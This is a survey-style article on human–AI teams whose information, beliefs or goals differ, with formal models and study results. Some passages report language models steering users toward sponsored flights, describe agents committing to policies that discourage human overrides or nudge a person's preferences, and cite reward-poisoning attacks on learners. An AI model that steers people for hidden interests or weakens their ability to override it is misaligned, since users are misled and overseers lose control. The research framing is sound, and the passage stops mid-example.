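# How humans and AI agents work together when their information, their beliefs about each other and their goals differ

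## What can differ between a human and an agent who work together

In human–AI collaboration, a person and an AI system both contribute to one outcome. An *agent* here is an AI system that chooses actions or gives advice in a task it shares with a human. It may be a robot or booking program that acts for itself, or a diagnostic aid that only advises. Psychologists, roboticists and computer scientists study such pairs under names that include human–AI teaming and human–agent teaming.

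The usual reason to pair a human with an agent is *complementarity*, which means that the two do better together than either would alone. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) review 133 studies with human participants. They credit agents with fast computation and large-scale pattern recognition, and people with the ability to understand context and adapt to uncertain situations.

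Definitions of a human–AI team usually include a common goal. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, found five quite different types of team in 53 papers that used the label. They ask what it means to share a goal with an AI and at what level to look for a shared goal. A traveller and a booking agent can share the goal of booking a flight but prefer different flights. Even if they prefer the same flight, they may end up with the wrong one because one of them has old prices or misjudges what the other can see.

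### One task, two partners

Suppose a woman asks a booking agent to arrange her trip to a conference in Mumbai. Researchers describe such a task as a two-player decision process, and *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) sets out its parts. The *state* of the world at each moment includes which airline seats are free, what they cost and when the traveller has meetings. Each partner chooses an *action*. She can type a request or confirm a booking, and the agent can search, ask, recommend or book. The state and the two actions determine the probability of each possible next state. Each partner receives its own observations, which may not reveal the whole state. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, with higher numbers for better outcomes, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count.

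Emmons and colleagues use the same reward function for both partners and a single set of probabilities for how the world changes. People and agents who work together can disagree about both. A more general account therefore gives each partner its own version of six parts, and a mismatch is a difference between the partners' versions of a part.

| Part | What it is | When there is a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
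| Inputs | What a partner observes: data, sensor readings, files, messages | One partner observes something that the other does not |
| State representation | The features in which a partner describes the situation to itself | From the same flight listing, the agent extracts price, duration and stops, while the traveller counts working days lost |
| World model | Beliefs about what follows from which action | The agent's model predicts that 50 minutes is enough to change planes; the traveller expects to miss the second flight |
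| Mental model | Beliefs about the other partner: what it knows, wants, can do and will do | One partner's belief about the other is false |
| Constraints | Limits on acceptable actions that hold whatever the goal, such as a budget, a rule or a permission | One partner rules out an action that the other treats as open |
| Goal, or reward function | A numerical statement of how good each outcome is | The partners rank the same outcomes differently |

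The first three parts build on one another. Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, a concept from research on pilots and military command, has three similar levels, each of which depends on the one before: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean and projecting what will happen next. A partner that missed some information can therefore seem to hold a strange belief about the world, so it makes sense to check what it saw before asking how it reasons.

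Unlike a strong preference, a constraint is something a partner does not trade for other benefits. If the traveller's employer refunds no fare above \$700, a \$710 flight is unacceptable, however many hours it saves.

For mental models, unlike the other five parts, the comparison is between a belief and the partner it is about. The traveller and the agent can each be wrong about the other. *A Mental-Model Centric Landscape of Human-AI Symbiosis* (Zahedi, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2022) separates these beliefs in a scheme of six models, in which each partner has a view of the whole task, a model of themselves and a model of the other. The scheme also includes the true task, which neither partner knows. It does not assume that the partners' objectives agree. It leaves out beliefs about beliefs about beliefs, on the grounds that people seldom reason that far.

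### How the partners choose

A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every situation a partner may meet. Formally, a situation is everything the partner has observed and done so far. For example, a policy might include "Book the cheapest direct flight, and ask first if two fares are within \$50 of each other". A partner's policy is a *best response* to the other's policy if, by the partner's own beliefs, it maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ is the discount factor. A partner with a false world model can calculate this expected value correctly and still choose badly.

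Two policies can each be a best response to the other and still work poorly together. Suppose the agent ignores the free-text box on the booking form. The traveller then has no reason to write in it, and as long as she writes nothing, the agent loses nothing by ignoring it. Both would gain if she wrote notes and the agent used them, but neither gains by changing alone. *Commitment* can solve this problem. One partner fixes its policy in advance, so that the other can respond to it. If the operator guarantees that the agent will use every note, the traveller's best response is to write some. In *Multi-View Decision Processes*, Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues (2017) apply commitment to a pair in which only one partner has the correct world model.

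People do not reliably choose the action they value most. A common model of this is the *Boltzmann-rational human*, who chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × value), where β measures how closely choices follow values. If a traveller is choosing between two flights and values one of them one unit more than the other, she picks the better flight half the time at β = 0, about 73 percent of the time at β = 1, and about 95 percent at β = 3. An agent that learns from her choices needs a model of this kind. If it sets β too high, it will mistake an accidental click for a preference.

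### The trip to Mumbai

Four facts about the traveller and her agent are enough to cause four failures. The agent has access to live fares. The traveller's employer refunds at most \$700, but nobody has written this rule down. She believes the agent can see her calendar, but it cannot. One airline pays the agent's operator a commission.

She first writes, "Take the morning flight on Thursday, it's the cheapest." It was the cheapest when she looked the evening before, but overnight the fare rose to \$690, and an afternoon flight now costs \$560. The agent books the morning flight as told, and the trip costs \$130 more than it had to. This is a mismatch of inputs, because her reasoning was sound but she lacked the current fares, which were in the agent's data.

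Having different information is also a reason for a human and an agent to work together. Choosing the right flight, for example, takes both the traveller's knowledge of her price limit and the agent's knowledge of the fares. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) treats a physician's own knowledge and an AI system's output as two signals about one unknown state, which the physician has to combine into a diagnosis. If the physician could work out the AI system's output from their own knowledge, the output would add nothing.

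The return flight goes wrong in another way. The agent picks a 14:00 departure, but the traveller's calendar shows a meeting in Mumbai at 15:00. The inputs differ here too, but that difference alone would have done no harm, because she would have typed in the meeting time if she had known that the agent could not see her calendar. The error came from her mistaken mental model of the agent. Either giving the agent access to the calendar or telling her on the screen that it had none would have prevented the error.

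In the third failure, the agent recommends a non-stop flight at \$940 over a one-stop flight at \$640 because the non-stop saves four hours. Many travellers would agree, but this one cannot claim the money back, so the mismatch is in constraints. Molinaro, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Goals as a Representational Layer for Human–AI Collaboration* that such gaps are common because people leave many of their aims unspoken and are unaware of some of them. An agent cannot fully close the gap by inferring aims from behaviour, since priorities and constraints may not show in anything it observes.

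If the non-stop flight instead belongs to the airline that pays the commission, the mismatch is one of goals. The agent still recommends the flight and gives the same reason, that it saves four hours, so she sees the same thing on her screen in both cases.

An agent that does not know the human's goal or limits needs a different remedy from an agent that has another goal. The first agent tries to do what is best for the traveller but is unsure what that is. It may assign a 60 percent chance that she cares most about time and a 40 percent chance that she cares most about money. Each thing she tells the agent changes those probabilities and improves its service. Emmons and colleagues study assistance games, a class of models with this form, in which both partners share one reward function that only the human knows. An agent with another goal may know her wishes perfectly and still choose against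 them, and further facts about her may only make it better at steering her.

So one test is to tell the agent about the \$700 rule and see whether the recommendation changes. But an agent paid by an airline may obey an explicit limit and still favour that airline below it. A cleaner test removes the commission and holds everything else fixed. Liu (2026), in *TourMart*, builds an audit of travel agents on that idea, arguing that sales figures can't reveal steering because they rise both when an agent steers customers and when it finds them a better match. In Liu's simulation, the same artificial traveller considers the same package twice, once after a message from an agent whose instructions mention commission and once after a bare factual description. With the language model Qwen-14B as the traveller, the agent's message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points across 143 cases. With the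 smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the rise was 3.5 points, which could have been chance with that number of cases. Liu chose close decisions that a message could change, so these are not rates for ordinary bookings. The two messages also differ in sales language, so some of the effect may be plain persuasion.

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeats an experiment from *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), in which most of 23 language models recommended a sponsored flight at about twice the price of the alternative. The operator's instructions name three airlines as sponsors, and a user asks for help getting to Mumbai. The model can offer two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one at \$1,200 to \$1,500 and another at \$500 to \$700. The flights differ in little else, so hardly any preference the traveller might have would favour the more expensive one,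 and ignorance of those preferences is a poor explanation for recommending it. Across twelve models, with 100 trials each, the share of sponsored recommendations ranged from 17 to 81 percent. These figures depend on how the answers are labelled. In a first attempt, a tight output limit on the model that did the labelling lowered the measured rate to 4.7 percent.

When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the average fell from 46.9 to 1.0 percent in the ten open-weight models and from 53 percent to zero in the two from OpenAI. An aim that one short request can override looks more like one instruction among several than like a fixed reward function. So "has another goal" may describe the particular instructions a language model was given better than it describes the model.

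### Shared mental models and common ground

Psychologists found similar problems in teams of people. In 1993 Converse, Cannon-Bowers and Salas proposed that a team works well when its members have a *shared mental model*, meaning similar knowledge of the task and of one another, which lets each member predict what the others will need and do. "Mental model" is broader here than in the table above because it includes beliefs about the task as well as beliefs about the partner. The evidence from human teams is fairly good. *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a review of the field, cites a study of 71 military combat teams in which similarity in both kinds of knowledge predicted performance.

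Similarity is not enough, however, because a whole team can agree and be wrong. If the traveller and the agent both wrongly count on 50 minutes to change planes, she can still miss her second flight. Full similarity is not desirable either. Teams divide labour because no member can master the whole task, and members don't need to know every fact if they can get the ones they need from each other. Psychologists call this arrangement transactive memory. For example, the traveller doesn't need to know the fares of forty flights she will never take.

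The partners need compatible expectations, and these can come from quite different beliefs. If the human and the agent each believe "my partner checks the dates for clashes", nobody checks, even though their beliefs are worded identically. The dates do get checked if the agent believes "she checks" and the human believes "I check".

*Common ground* is the mutual understanding that people build and maintain in conversation. The review says it grows in a cycle: one person states a view, the other checks and clarifies it, they accept or reject it, and each says where they now stand. An agent that wrote "I cannot see your calendar; is 14:00 on Monday free?" would start such a cycle, and her answer would settle the question for both of them.

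In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) counted the discrepancies that remain between people's mental models when they work from different information. In each of twenty human pairs, one player had written descriptions of the targets but a poor view of the terrain, and the other had strong binoculars but no descriptions. The analysis, which used a language model for labelling, found 1,447 discrepancies. Most were omissions, where one player's mental model lacked something in the other's. Contradictions were less common, and plainly false beliefs were rare. The researchers note that an omission can be harmless if the partner can supply the fact on request, whereas a contradiction does most damage when both partners have to act at the same moment.

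It is much less certain that these findings apply to a human and an agent. The 2022 review found no measured link between any version of the shared mental model and better performance in a human–AI team. In one experiment it covers, people who felt a stronger shared understanding with a virtual partner also trusted that partner more. However, the participants rated the shared understanding themselves, and nobody compared their beliefs with what the agent actually represented.

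## Formal models of partners who disagree about how the world works

A human and an agent can want the same outcome and still work against each other when they expect different results from the same action. Dimitrakakis and colleagues modeled this case, with a semi-autonomous car as their motivating example. A driver who overestimates the danger of rare accidents may take the wheel from a system that was driving well, which makes the outcome they both want less likely.

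A *multi-view decision process* resembles the two-player decision process described earlier, but has two sets of transition probabilities. The agent's set, μ₁, is correct, and the human's set, μ₂, may be wrong. Both partners see the state, act at each step, and receive the same reward, a number between 0 and 1. But each calculates expected reward from their own set of probabilities, so they can rank the same plans differently.

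The agent commits to a policy at the start, and the human observes it and plays her best response according to μ₂. Game theorists call this leader–follower arrangement a Stackelberg game. The agent must find the policy that does best under μ₁, given that the human will respond according to μ₂. Few people could calculate a best response to a machine that is new to them, and Dimitrakakis and colleagues present the assumption that she does so as the end point of a longer period in which the human adapts to the agent.

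### A choice of three lanes

Suppose a car makes a single choice between three lanes. Faster lanes bring more reward but more risk, and an accident counts as −10. The driver believes that every accident is 25 times as likely as it really is.

| Lane | Reward without an accident | True risk | True value | Risk she believes in | Value she expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 1% | 9.8 | 25% | 5.0 |
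| Middle | 8 | 0.2% | 7.96 | 5% | 7.1 |
| Slow | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The agent picks the lane, and the driver can override it, which lowers both partners' payoff by 1. If the agent picks the fast lane, the driver expects 5.0 from staying there and 7.1 − 1 = 6.1 from moving to the middle lane, so she overrides and the pair gets 7.96 − 1 = 6.96. If the agent picks the middle lane itself, she has no reason to override it and the pair gets 7.96.

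The agent can do better still by committing to a gamble in which it takes the fast lane with probability p and the middle lane otherwise. The driver has to decide whether to take over before she sees which lane it will be. Leaving the car alone is worth 7.1 − 2.1p to her, and taking over is worth 6.1, so she leaves it alone as long as p is below 1/2.1, or about 0.476. With p just under that limit, the pair gets about 8.84. At the limit, she is indifferent and might take over. If she saw the lane first, she would override every time the fast lane came up, and the gamble would do worse than choosing the middle lane.

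Raising the override cost to 3 also changes the outcome. She then expects only 4.1 from taking over, so she doesn't override the choice of the fast lane, and the pair gets the full 9.8.

### What a wrong model can cost

An agent with a correct model might plan as if the human shared it. In the lane example, this naive agent insists on the fast lane. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that the naive policy never beats the best commitment, and that the best commitment never beats what two partners with correct models could achieve together. With an override cost of 1, the naive policy has a value of 6.96, the best commitment 8.84, and two partners with correct models 9.8.

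They also put a ceiling on what the naive agent loses, compared with two partners who both act on the correct model:

loss ≤ 2γ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

The term ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖ measures how far apart the two world models are. For each state and pair of actions, the models' disagreement is the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each possible next state. The term is the largest such sum in the task. For the fast lane, the sum is |0.99 − 0.75| + |0.01 − 0.25| = 0.48. The term is 0 if the models agree everywhere and can't exceed 2. As the discount factor γ approaches 1, the ceiling rises steeply, because an early mistake can affect many later rewards.

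In practice, the upper bound on the loss is very high. At γ = 0.95, the value used in the simulations, it is 760 times the distance between the models. With rewards between 0 and 1, no pair can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.026. A disagreement of 0.48 is far above that. NIPS (2017) accepted the paper and published three reviews of it. Two of the reviewers complained that they could not judge how tight or interesting the bounds were.

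A second bound is based on what the human does rather than what she believes. A partner's *influence* is the most they can shift the probabilities of the next state by changing their action while the other's action stays fixed. The loss depends on how far the human's actual policy departs from the one the agent hoped for, weighted by her influence. A driver can therefore be badly wrong about a lane she would never choose without adding to the loss.

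When the human and the agent have different world models, the agent's real influence can differ from the influence the human believes it has. This difference can help the agent. Suppose the human responds to the naive policy in a way the agent doesn't want, and the agent would like to adjust to her response without causing her to change it again. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show that the agent has more room to adjust if she strongly prefers her current response to the alternatives, and if the adjustment has a large real effect but looks minor to her.

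### Computing the best commitment

Partners who share a reward function but disagree about how the world works can face all the strategic difficulties of a conflict of interest, so planning for them is in general no easier than planning for opponents. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show how to rewrite any two-player game with two different reward functions as a multi-view decision process with one reward function and two world models. Earlier work had shown that computing the best commitment in such games is NP-hard, so it is also NP-hard in multi-view decision processes. This means that no known method solves every large case in reasonable time.

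The problem is hard partly because the human's choice now depends on what the agent has committed to do later. A nervous driver may accept the fast lane for a minute if she knows that the car will then move over. The agent's best action may depend on what happened before as well as on the current state. Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis (2021), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games*, found that when the human responds imperfectly, there may be no single commitment that is best from every starting state.

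Dimitrakakis and colleagues use an approximate method, *backwards induction*, which starts at the last step of the task and works back to the first. In each state, it solves a linear program (an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints) for each action the human could take. The program finds the probabilities for the agent's actions that give the highest value under μ₁, among those that make the human's action at least as good for her, under μ₂, as any other. The method keeps the best of these solutions and records its value for both partners before moving back a step.

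For the lane example, let f, m and s be the probabilities of the fast, middle and slow lanes. The program for the human action "leave the car alone" maximises 9.8f + 7.96m + 6s subject to 5f + 7.1m + 6s ≥ 6.1 and f + m + s = 1. The 6.1 is what she expects from her best override. The solution is f ≈ 0.476 and m ≈ 0.524, the gamble described above. No program in which she takes over yields more than 6.96. The method is exact in a one-step problem, but over many steps it has no guarantee of how close it gets to the best commitment, as one of the conference reviewers objected.

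### Simulated drivers and foragers

Dimitrakakis and colleagues tested the method in two simulated tasks of 100 steps. In both, the human could override the agent but incurred a penalty for doing so. The first task was set on a highway with several lanes, and the human overestimated the risk of accidents. In the second, the pair searched a five-by-five grid for food while maintaining a shelter that could collapse. The human again overestimated the relevant probabilities and believed diagonal moves fail more often than they do.

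Agents that knew the human's wrong model did considerably better than the naive agent in both tasks, and considerably better than a pair in which both partners acted on that wrong model. Agents that could randomise did only slightly better than those that could not, so the gain from randomising in the lane example is probably larger than usual.

When the override cost was low, the naive agent surprisingly did worse than the other weaker arrangement, an agent that simply adopted the human's wrong model. The human got her way with either agent, but with the naive one she incurred the cost of every override. The same happens in the lane example, where the naive agent gets 6.96, while an agent that shares the driver's fears picks the middle lane and gets 7.96. At an override cost of 3 the order reverses, because the driver then tolerates the fast lane. *Research Spotlight*, a summary of this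 line of work from Saarland Informatics Campus, concludes that making one partner's model more accurate can lower joint performance unless that partner allows for the other's errors.

These simulations are limited evidence about people because the simulated human always computes a best response and never revises her beliefs. In the highway task, a single parameter set the penalties for overriding and for driving slowly, so varying it doesn't isolate the effect of a larger override penalty.

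### A human who keeps changing

Real drivers change their habits as they get used to an autopilot. *Learning to Collaborate in Markov Decision Processes* (Radanovic, Devidze and colleagues, 2019) drops the assumption that the human best-responds according to a known model and lets her change in ways the agent cannot predict. The pair repeats the same task for T episodes. In each episode, both partners fix their policies without knowing the other's choice, and each sees the other's policy afterwards. The agent knows how the world works and what the rewards are.

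Radanovic and colleagues judge the agent by its *regret*, the total reward it missed compared with the best single policy it could have kept throughout, given what the human did. If regret grows more slowly than T, the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero. They design a learning algorithm whose regret grows no faster than

T^max{1 − 3α/7, 1/4}

The number α describes how steady the human is. In any state, the total change in her action probabilities from one episode to the next must be at most of order T^(−α), where T is the number of episodes and α is above zero. At α = 1, going from 100 episodes to 10,000 cuts the guaranteed upper bound on the average shortfall about sevenfold. Small changes can still add up over many episodes. With α = 1/2 and 10,000 episodes, her policy may shift by about 0.01 each time, which is enough to reverse it completely dozens of times.

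The algorithm uses only recent episodes, because the human's behaviour has changed since the older ones. A simple way to do this is to restart the learning at fixed intervals, but the agent's behaviour could then change abruptly at each restart, and Radanovic and colleagues point out that a person may react badly to that. They prefer to average the policies learned from windows of different lengths, so that the agent, like the human, changes gradually.

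The requirement of slow change comes from a computational obstacle. Suppose the human may change by a fixed amount in every episode, however many there are, and her actions fully affect what happens next. An efficient algorithm with slowly growing regret would then also solve a hard version of *learning parity with noise*, the problem of finding which hidden set of bits determines whether an answer is odd or even when some of the answers are wrong. Most computer scientists believe that no efficient solution exists. The obstacle applies to the worst case, but an ordinary driver's changes may well have a pattern that an agent could exploit.

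Low regret alone doesn't guarantee a good team, because regret is measured with the human's behaviour taken as given, and she might have behaved better with another agent. Radanovic and colleagues therefore add a condition called *smoothness*, which limits how much the human can reduce the return when the agent follows its part of an optimal pair of policies. Two numbers, λ and μ, describe that limit (this μ is unrelated to the world models above). Over many long episodes, the pair is then guaranteed at least a share λ/(1 + μ) of the best possible return. With λ = 0.9 and μ = 0.2, that share is 75 percent.

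### Changing the rewards or the environment

So far the agent has influenced the human through its own actions, but it could also change the rewards for her choices. In the lane example, she leaves the car in the fast lane if the override cost rises from 1 to anything above 2.1, or if she gets a bonus of more than 1.1 for leaving it there. If the bonus comes out of the pair's own total, about 8.7 remains, slightly less than the gamble yields without a bonus.

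Zhang and Parkes studied such incentives in 2008 under the name *environment design*. Kleine Büning and colleagues apply the idea to the agent's policy. In their example, a human walks through a maze towards a target while the agent decides which doors to unlock. Once the agent commits to a policy, the human in effect faces a maze with a fixed layout, so choosing a policy amounts to designing her environment. The policy changes the consequences of her actions but not her rewards.

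The same mathematics describes an attack. In *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (2020), an attacker picks a target policy and alters the rewards or transition probabilities during training so that a learning algorithm adopts it. The paper notes that this problem is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching, in which a teacher chooses a learner's experiences, but distinguishes it from ordinary reward shaping, which speeds up learning without changing which policy is best. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and Devidze, 2020) gives upper and lower bounds on the effort an attack requires and concludes that under mild conditions the attacker can teach any target policy. These results concern reinforcement-learning algorithms, so they don't measure how easily a person could be steered. A helper differs from an attacker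 in whose interests the target policy serves and in whether the human knows about the steering, neither of which appears in the formulas. Undisclosed steering is open to the objection that it manipulates her.

### When the agent is wrong

The multi-view decision process assumes that the agent's model is correct. Suppose instead that the road is as dangerous as the driver thinks, so that the true values are 5.0, 7.1 and 6. The agent's gamble then yields 6.1, while the middle lane would have yielded 7.1. Compared with choosing the middle lane, the gamble gains 0.88 if the agent is right and loses 1.0 if the driver is right, so it is worthwhile only if the agent has more than about a 53 percent chance of being right. Discouraging overrides increases the possible gain to 1.84 and the possible loss to 2.1, and it also makes it harder for the driver to correct a mistaken agent.

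In the model, both partners keep their beliefs to the end, even though much is at stake. If they learned from their disagreement, as one would expect, a driver might take the agent's preference for the fast lane as a sign that the lane is safer than she thought, and the agent might take her override as a warning.

The agent also has to know what the human believes. If the driver values the fast lane at 4.5 rather than 5.0, she accepts the gamble only up to p = 0.385. An agent that commits to 0.47 provokes an override and gets 6.96, a full point less than it would have got from the middle lane. A more cautious agent could choose p = 0.35, which either driver would accept, and get about 8.6. An earlier working paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports from experiments that the agent's beliefs about the human's model need not be accurate for it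 to help. That is compatible with the lane example. The calculated optimum lies right at the point where the human is about to take over, so a small error there can sharply reduce the agent's payoff, while an agent that keeps some distance from that point can make small errors without provoking an override.

It is harder to tell whether the human is mistaken at all. A driver who knows the true risks but counts an accident as −490 instead of −10 values the lanes at 5.0, 7.0 and 6, almost exactly like the driver who exaggerates the risks, and she accepts the same penalty to override the fast lane. Steering a driver into the fast lane serves her goal if she is mistaken about the risks, but goes against it if she simply minds accidents more. Inferring goals from behaviour is a large problem of its own, and methods that learn a person's world model mostly avoid it by assuming the goal is known.

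### Learning the human's world model

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) infer a person's beliefs about physics from her actions in tasks whose reward functions they know. They assume she is Boltzmann-rational given those beliefs, and search for the physics that makes her actions most likely. With only one task, the search can go wrong, because any behavior is consistent with believing that every action leads straight to the target. They therefore use several tasks, or restrict the search to outcomes that are possible in reality.

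Their agent then uses the learned model to help the player without steering her. When she presses a key, it works out where she expected to go and takes the action that actually leads there. In a study with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player tries to land a spacecraft gently, the learned model explained the players' actions better than the real physics did, and the agent could use it to assist them. The method assumes that the player's beliefs stay fixed, so it suits someone who has practised and still finds the controls unintuitive, but not a beginner who is still learning them.

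An agent may also need to learn what its partner can do even when she isn't mistaken about anything. In the maze game in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a human and an agent take turns moving one token, but each faces different walls. The agent estimates the human's walls from her moves. It gives less weight to moves she doesn't make, which are only weak evidence of a wall, than to moves she makes, which prove that the way is open. Each partner can also mark the cells where they would like the other to go next. In a study with 18 students, the agent that planned with the whole marked route had a success rate 18.5 points higher than a simple shortest-path agent and 5.6 points higher than an agent that used only the next marked cell. All three agents learned the walls in the same way, but the shortest-path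 agent also used a simpler planning method, so the 18.5-point difference can't be attributed to the marked routes alone.

An agent can try to correct a partner's wrong belief instead of planning around it. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a robot and a human share a table of payoffs that only the robot knows correctly, and the human learns more of its entries as they play. The model specifies in advance how the human learns. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the learning rule from data, using a neural network to predict how a person's beliefs change after each observation. Their robot treats the person's current beliefs as part of the state of the world and plans actions that bring those beliefs closer to the truth, with a penalty for departing from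 the person's commands. In most of their simulations, the robot stopped intervening without being told to once the simulated human's beliefs were accurate enough. The same method can change what a person wants. In another simulation, Tian and colleagues assumed that the robot knew best where an object should go, and it led the simulated user to choose a different tray.

Tian and colleagues tested the teaching on ten people with technical backgrounds, who used finger gestures to guide a robot arm around four targets. Software gave the arm a steady drift that the participants had to discover. The teaching robot exaggerated the drift at first, which made it easier to notice, and participants' commands were closer to the ideal ones with teaching than without it (p = 0.001). Beliefs are not directly observable, so the researchers judged them by the participants' commands, which came from the same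 trials in which the robot was altering their input. It is therefore unclear whether the participants would still have steered better once the robot stopped helping.

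## Formal models of a human who misjudges the agent

The drift was a property of Tian and colleagues' robot arm, so the participants who steered badly at first were misjudging the robot. Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University studies such errors under the name *human-aware planning*. In *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems*, Kambhampati (2019) separates the agent's own model of its task from the model that the human attributes to the agent. Each model lists the initial facts, the goal, and the actions open to the agent, with each action's cost, requirements and effects. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal, and the best plan has the lowest total cost.

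When the agent's model differs from the one the human attributes to it, the agent's best plan can look wasteful or impossible to her. The agent can then do what she expects or correct her expectations. To do either, it needs an estimate of the model she attributes to it.

### Acting as expected or explaining

Suppose a hospital robot has to carry a blood sample from a ward to the laboratory. After a software update, it can call the lift, unlock the door between the lift and the laboratory, and push open the heavy door to the courtyard. Its battery also now lasts longer. The nurse who sends it knows none of this, so she expects it to use the ramp, which takes 10 minutes. The courtyard route would take 6 minutes and the lift route 4.

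In *explicable planning*, the robot works out which plan the nurse would expect, which is the best plan if the nurse's model were true. It then looks for a similar plan that it can carry out. Here it takes the ramp and loses six minutes. A plan can count as similar if it is only slightly worse than the expected plan under the nurse's model. Alternatively, as Kambhampati describes, the robot can learn from people's labels which behaviour they find understandable.

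In *model reconciliation*, the robot takes the lift and corrects the nurse's model so that taking the lift is the best plan in that model too. It searches for the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. If it told her only that it can call the lift, she would still expect it to get stuck at the locked door, so it also corrects her belief about the door. It doesn't need to mention the courtyard or the battery.

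Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), in *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, combine the two responses. Their planner chooses a plan and an explanation together, so as to minimise

number of corrections + α × (cost of the plan − cost of the agent's best plan)

on the condition that the plan is the best one in the nurse's corrected model. A low α makes explaining relatively expensive. The choice is easier to follow if each correction has a price in minutes, which is 1/α. The table adds this price to the travel time.

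| Route | Travel time | Corrections needed | Total at 1 minute per correction | At 3 minutes | At 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 4 | 2 | **6** | 10 | 14 |
| Courtyard | 6 | 1 | 7 | **9** | 11 |
| Ramp | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | **10** |

The robot should take the lift and explain itself if a correction takes less than 2 minutes. If a correction takes more than 4 minutes, it should take the ramp and say nothing. Between 2 and 4 minutes, the courtyard is best, although it is neither the fastest route nor the one the nurse expects.

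The method can also make a suboptimal plan look optimal, which is a weakness the courtyard route shows. The robot truthfully tells the nurse only that it can open the courtyard door, and she concludes that the courtyard is the fastest way. Her corrected model still leaves out the lift, so she has no reason to ask for a better plan, even though the robot's is two minutes slower than the best one.

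A small explanation can also stop working when the agent explains more later. Suppose the lift is out of order one day, and the robot goes through the courtyard after telling the nurse only about the courtyard door. The next day it tells her that it can use the lift and unlock the laboratory door. Yesterday's route now looks like a mistake to her, because nobody told her that the lift was broken. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) describes a longer type of explanation that stays valid whatever the agent explains afterwards.

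Sometimes the expected plan is unsafe or impossible. In a demonstration of the 2017 planner, rubble blocks the path that a commander expects a rescue robot to take. If the robot stays close to that path by clearing a different obstacle, it has to report only the blockage. To justify its own best route, it must also report two newly opened passages.

Finding the best combination takes a lot of computation, because the planner must solve a new planning problem for every set of corrections it considers. On one test problem, in which a robot mixes drinks, the search took 19 seconds when the models had two differences and 93 minutes when they had ten.

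The basic method assumes that the agent knows the human's model and that the human can work out the best plan as well as a computer can. The survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) covers attempts to relax both assumptions. For example, if the nurse asks "Why didn't you take the ramp?", the robot can use her question to estimate what she believes.

### Tests of explanations with people

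Chakraborti and colleagues had 27 people play the commander of a rescue robot. Each participant saw 12 maps that might be out of date and judged whether the robot's plan was the best one. They earned 50 points for a correct answer and lost 5 for each explanation they requested. On average, the robot's best plan had a cost of 5.5 units and needed 2.5 corrections to the map. The plan that looked best on the old map had a cost of 16 and needed none, and a compromise between the two had a cost of 8.5 and needed one.

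Participants asked for explanations significantly less often when the robot did what the old map suggested, though they still asked about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of finding the best route and to a scoring system that encouraged caution. Participants questioned the compromise about as often as the robot's own best plan, since both looked wrong on the old map. So a compromise shortens explanations but doesn't seem to make people ask for them less often. The reported counts are hard to reconcile with the design, because 27 people with 12 maps each make 324 cases, but the results refer to 447.

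Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues also asked whether people would explain plans in this way themselves. They gave 22 students a correct map, a plan and a teammate's faulty map, and asked them to justify the plan by marking changes on the faulty map. Most students who could choose how much to say marked every difference. Those told to use as little information as possible mostly produced the same kind of minimal explanation as the algorithm. Because that instruction nearly defines a minimal explanation, the result is better evidence that people can find one than that they naturally prefer one. The students were less sure that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary, and many added notes in their own words.

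### Teaching by doing

An agent's actions can also change what a human believes about it. Zahedi and colleagues classify this as implicit communication and give the example of a robot that shows how and why it fails at a task. In *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration*, a robot has to decide whether the benefits of such a demonstration outweigh the drawbacks.

A person and a robot clear a table together over several rounds. She puts cups in a blue bin, and the robot can try to pick up two bottles. She doesn't know that the robot can lift the farther bottle only if she empties it, or that the robot may knock the blue bin off the table unless she moves one of the bins. Their shared payoff is the number of objects in the bins at the end of a round.

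| Robot's action | She only clears the cups | She also moves a bin | She also moves a bin and empties the bottle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays idle | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Picks up the nearer bottle | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Picks up both bottles | 0 | 0 | 4 |

In each round the robot commits to a row, and the human chooses the column that seems best to her. At first she only clears the cups, whatever the robot does. After a round in which the robot tries to pick up a bottle, she learns the true payoffs in the row the robot chose with a fixed probability of 0.9. She learns nothing about the other rows.

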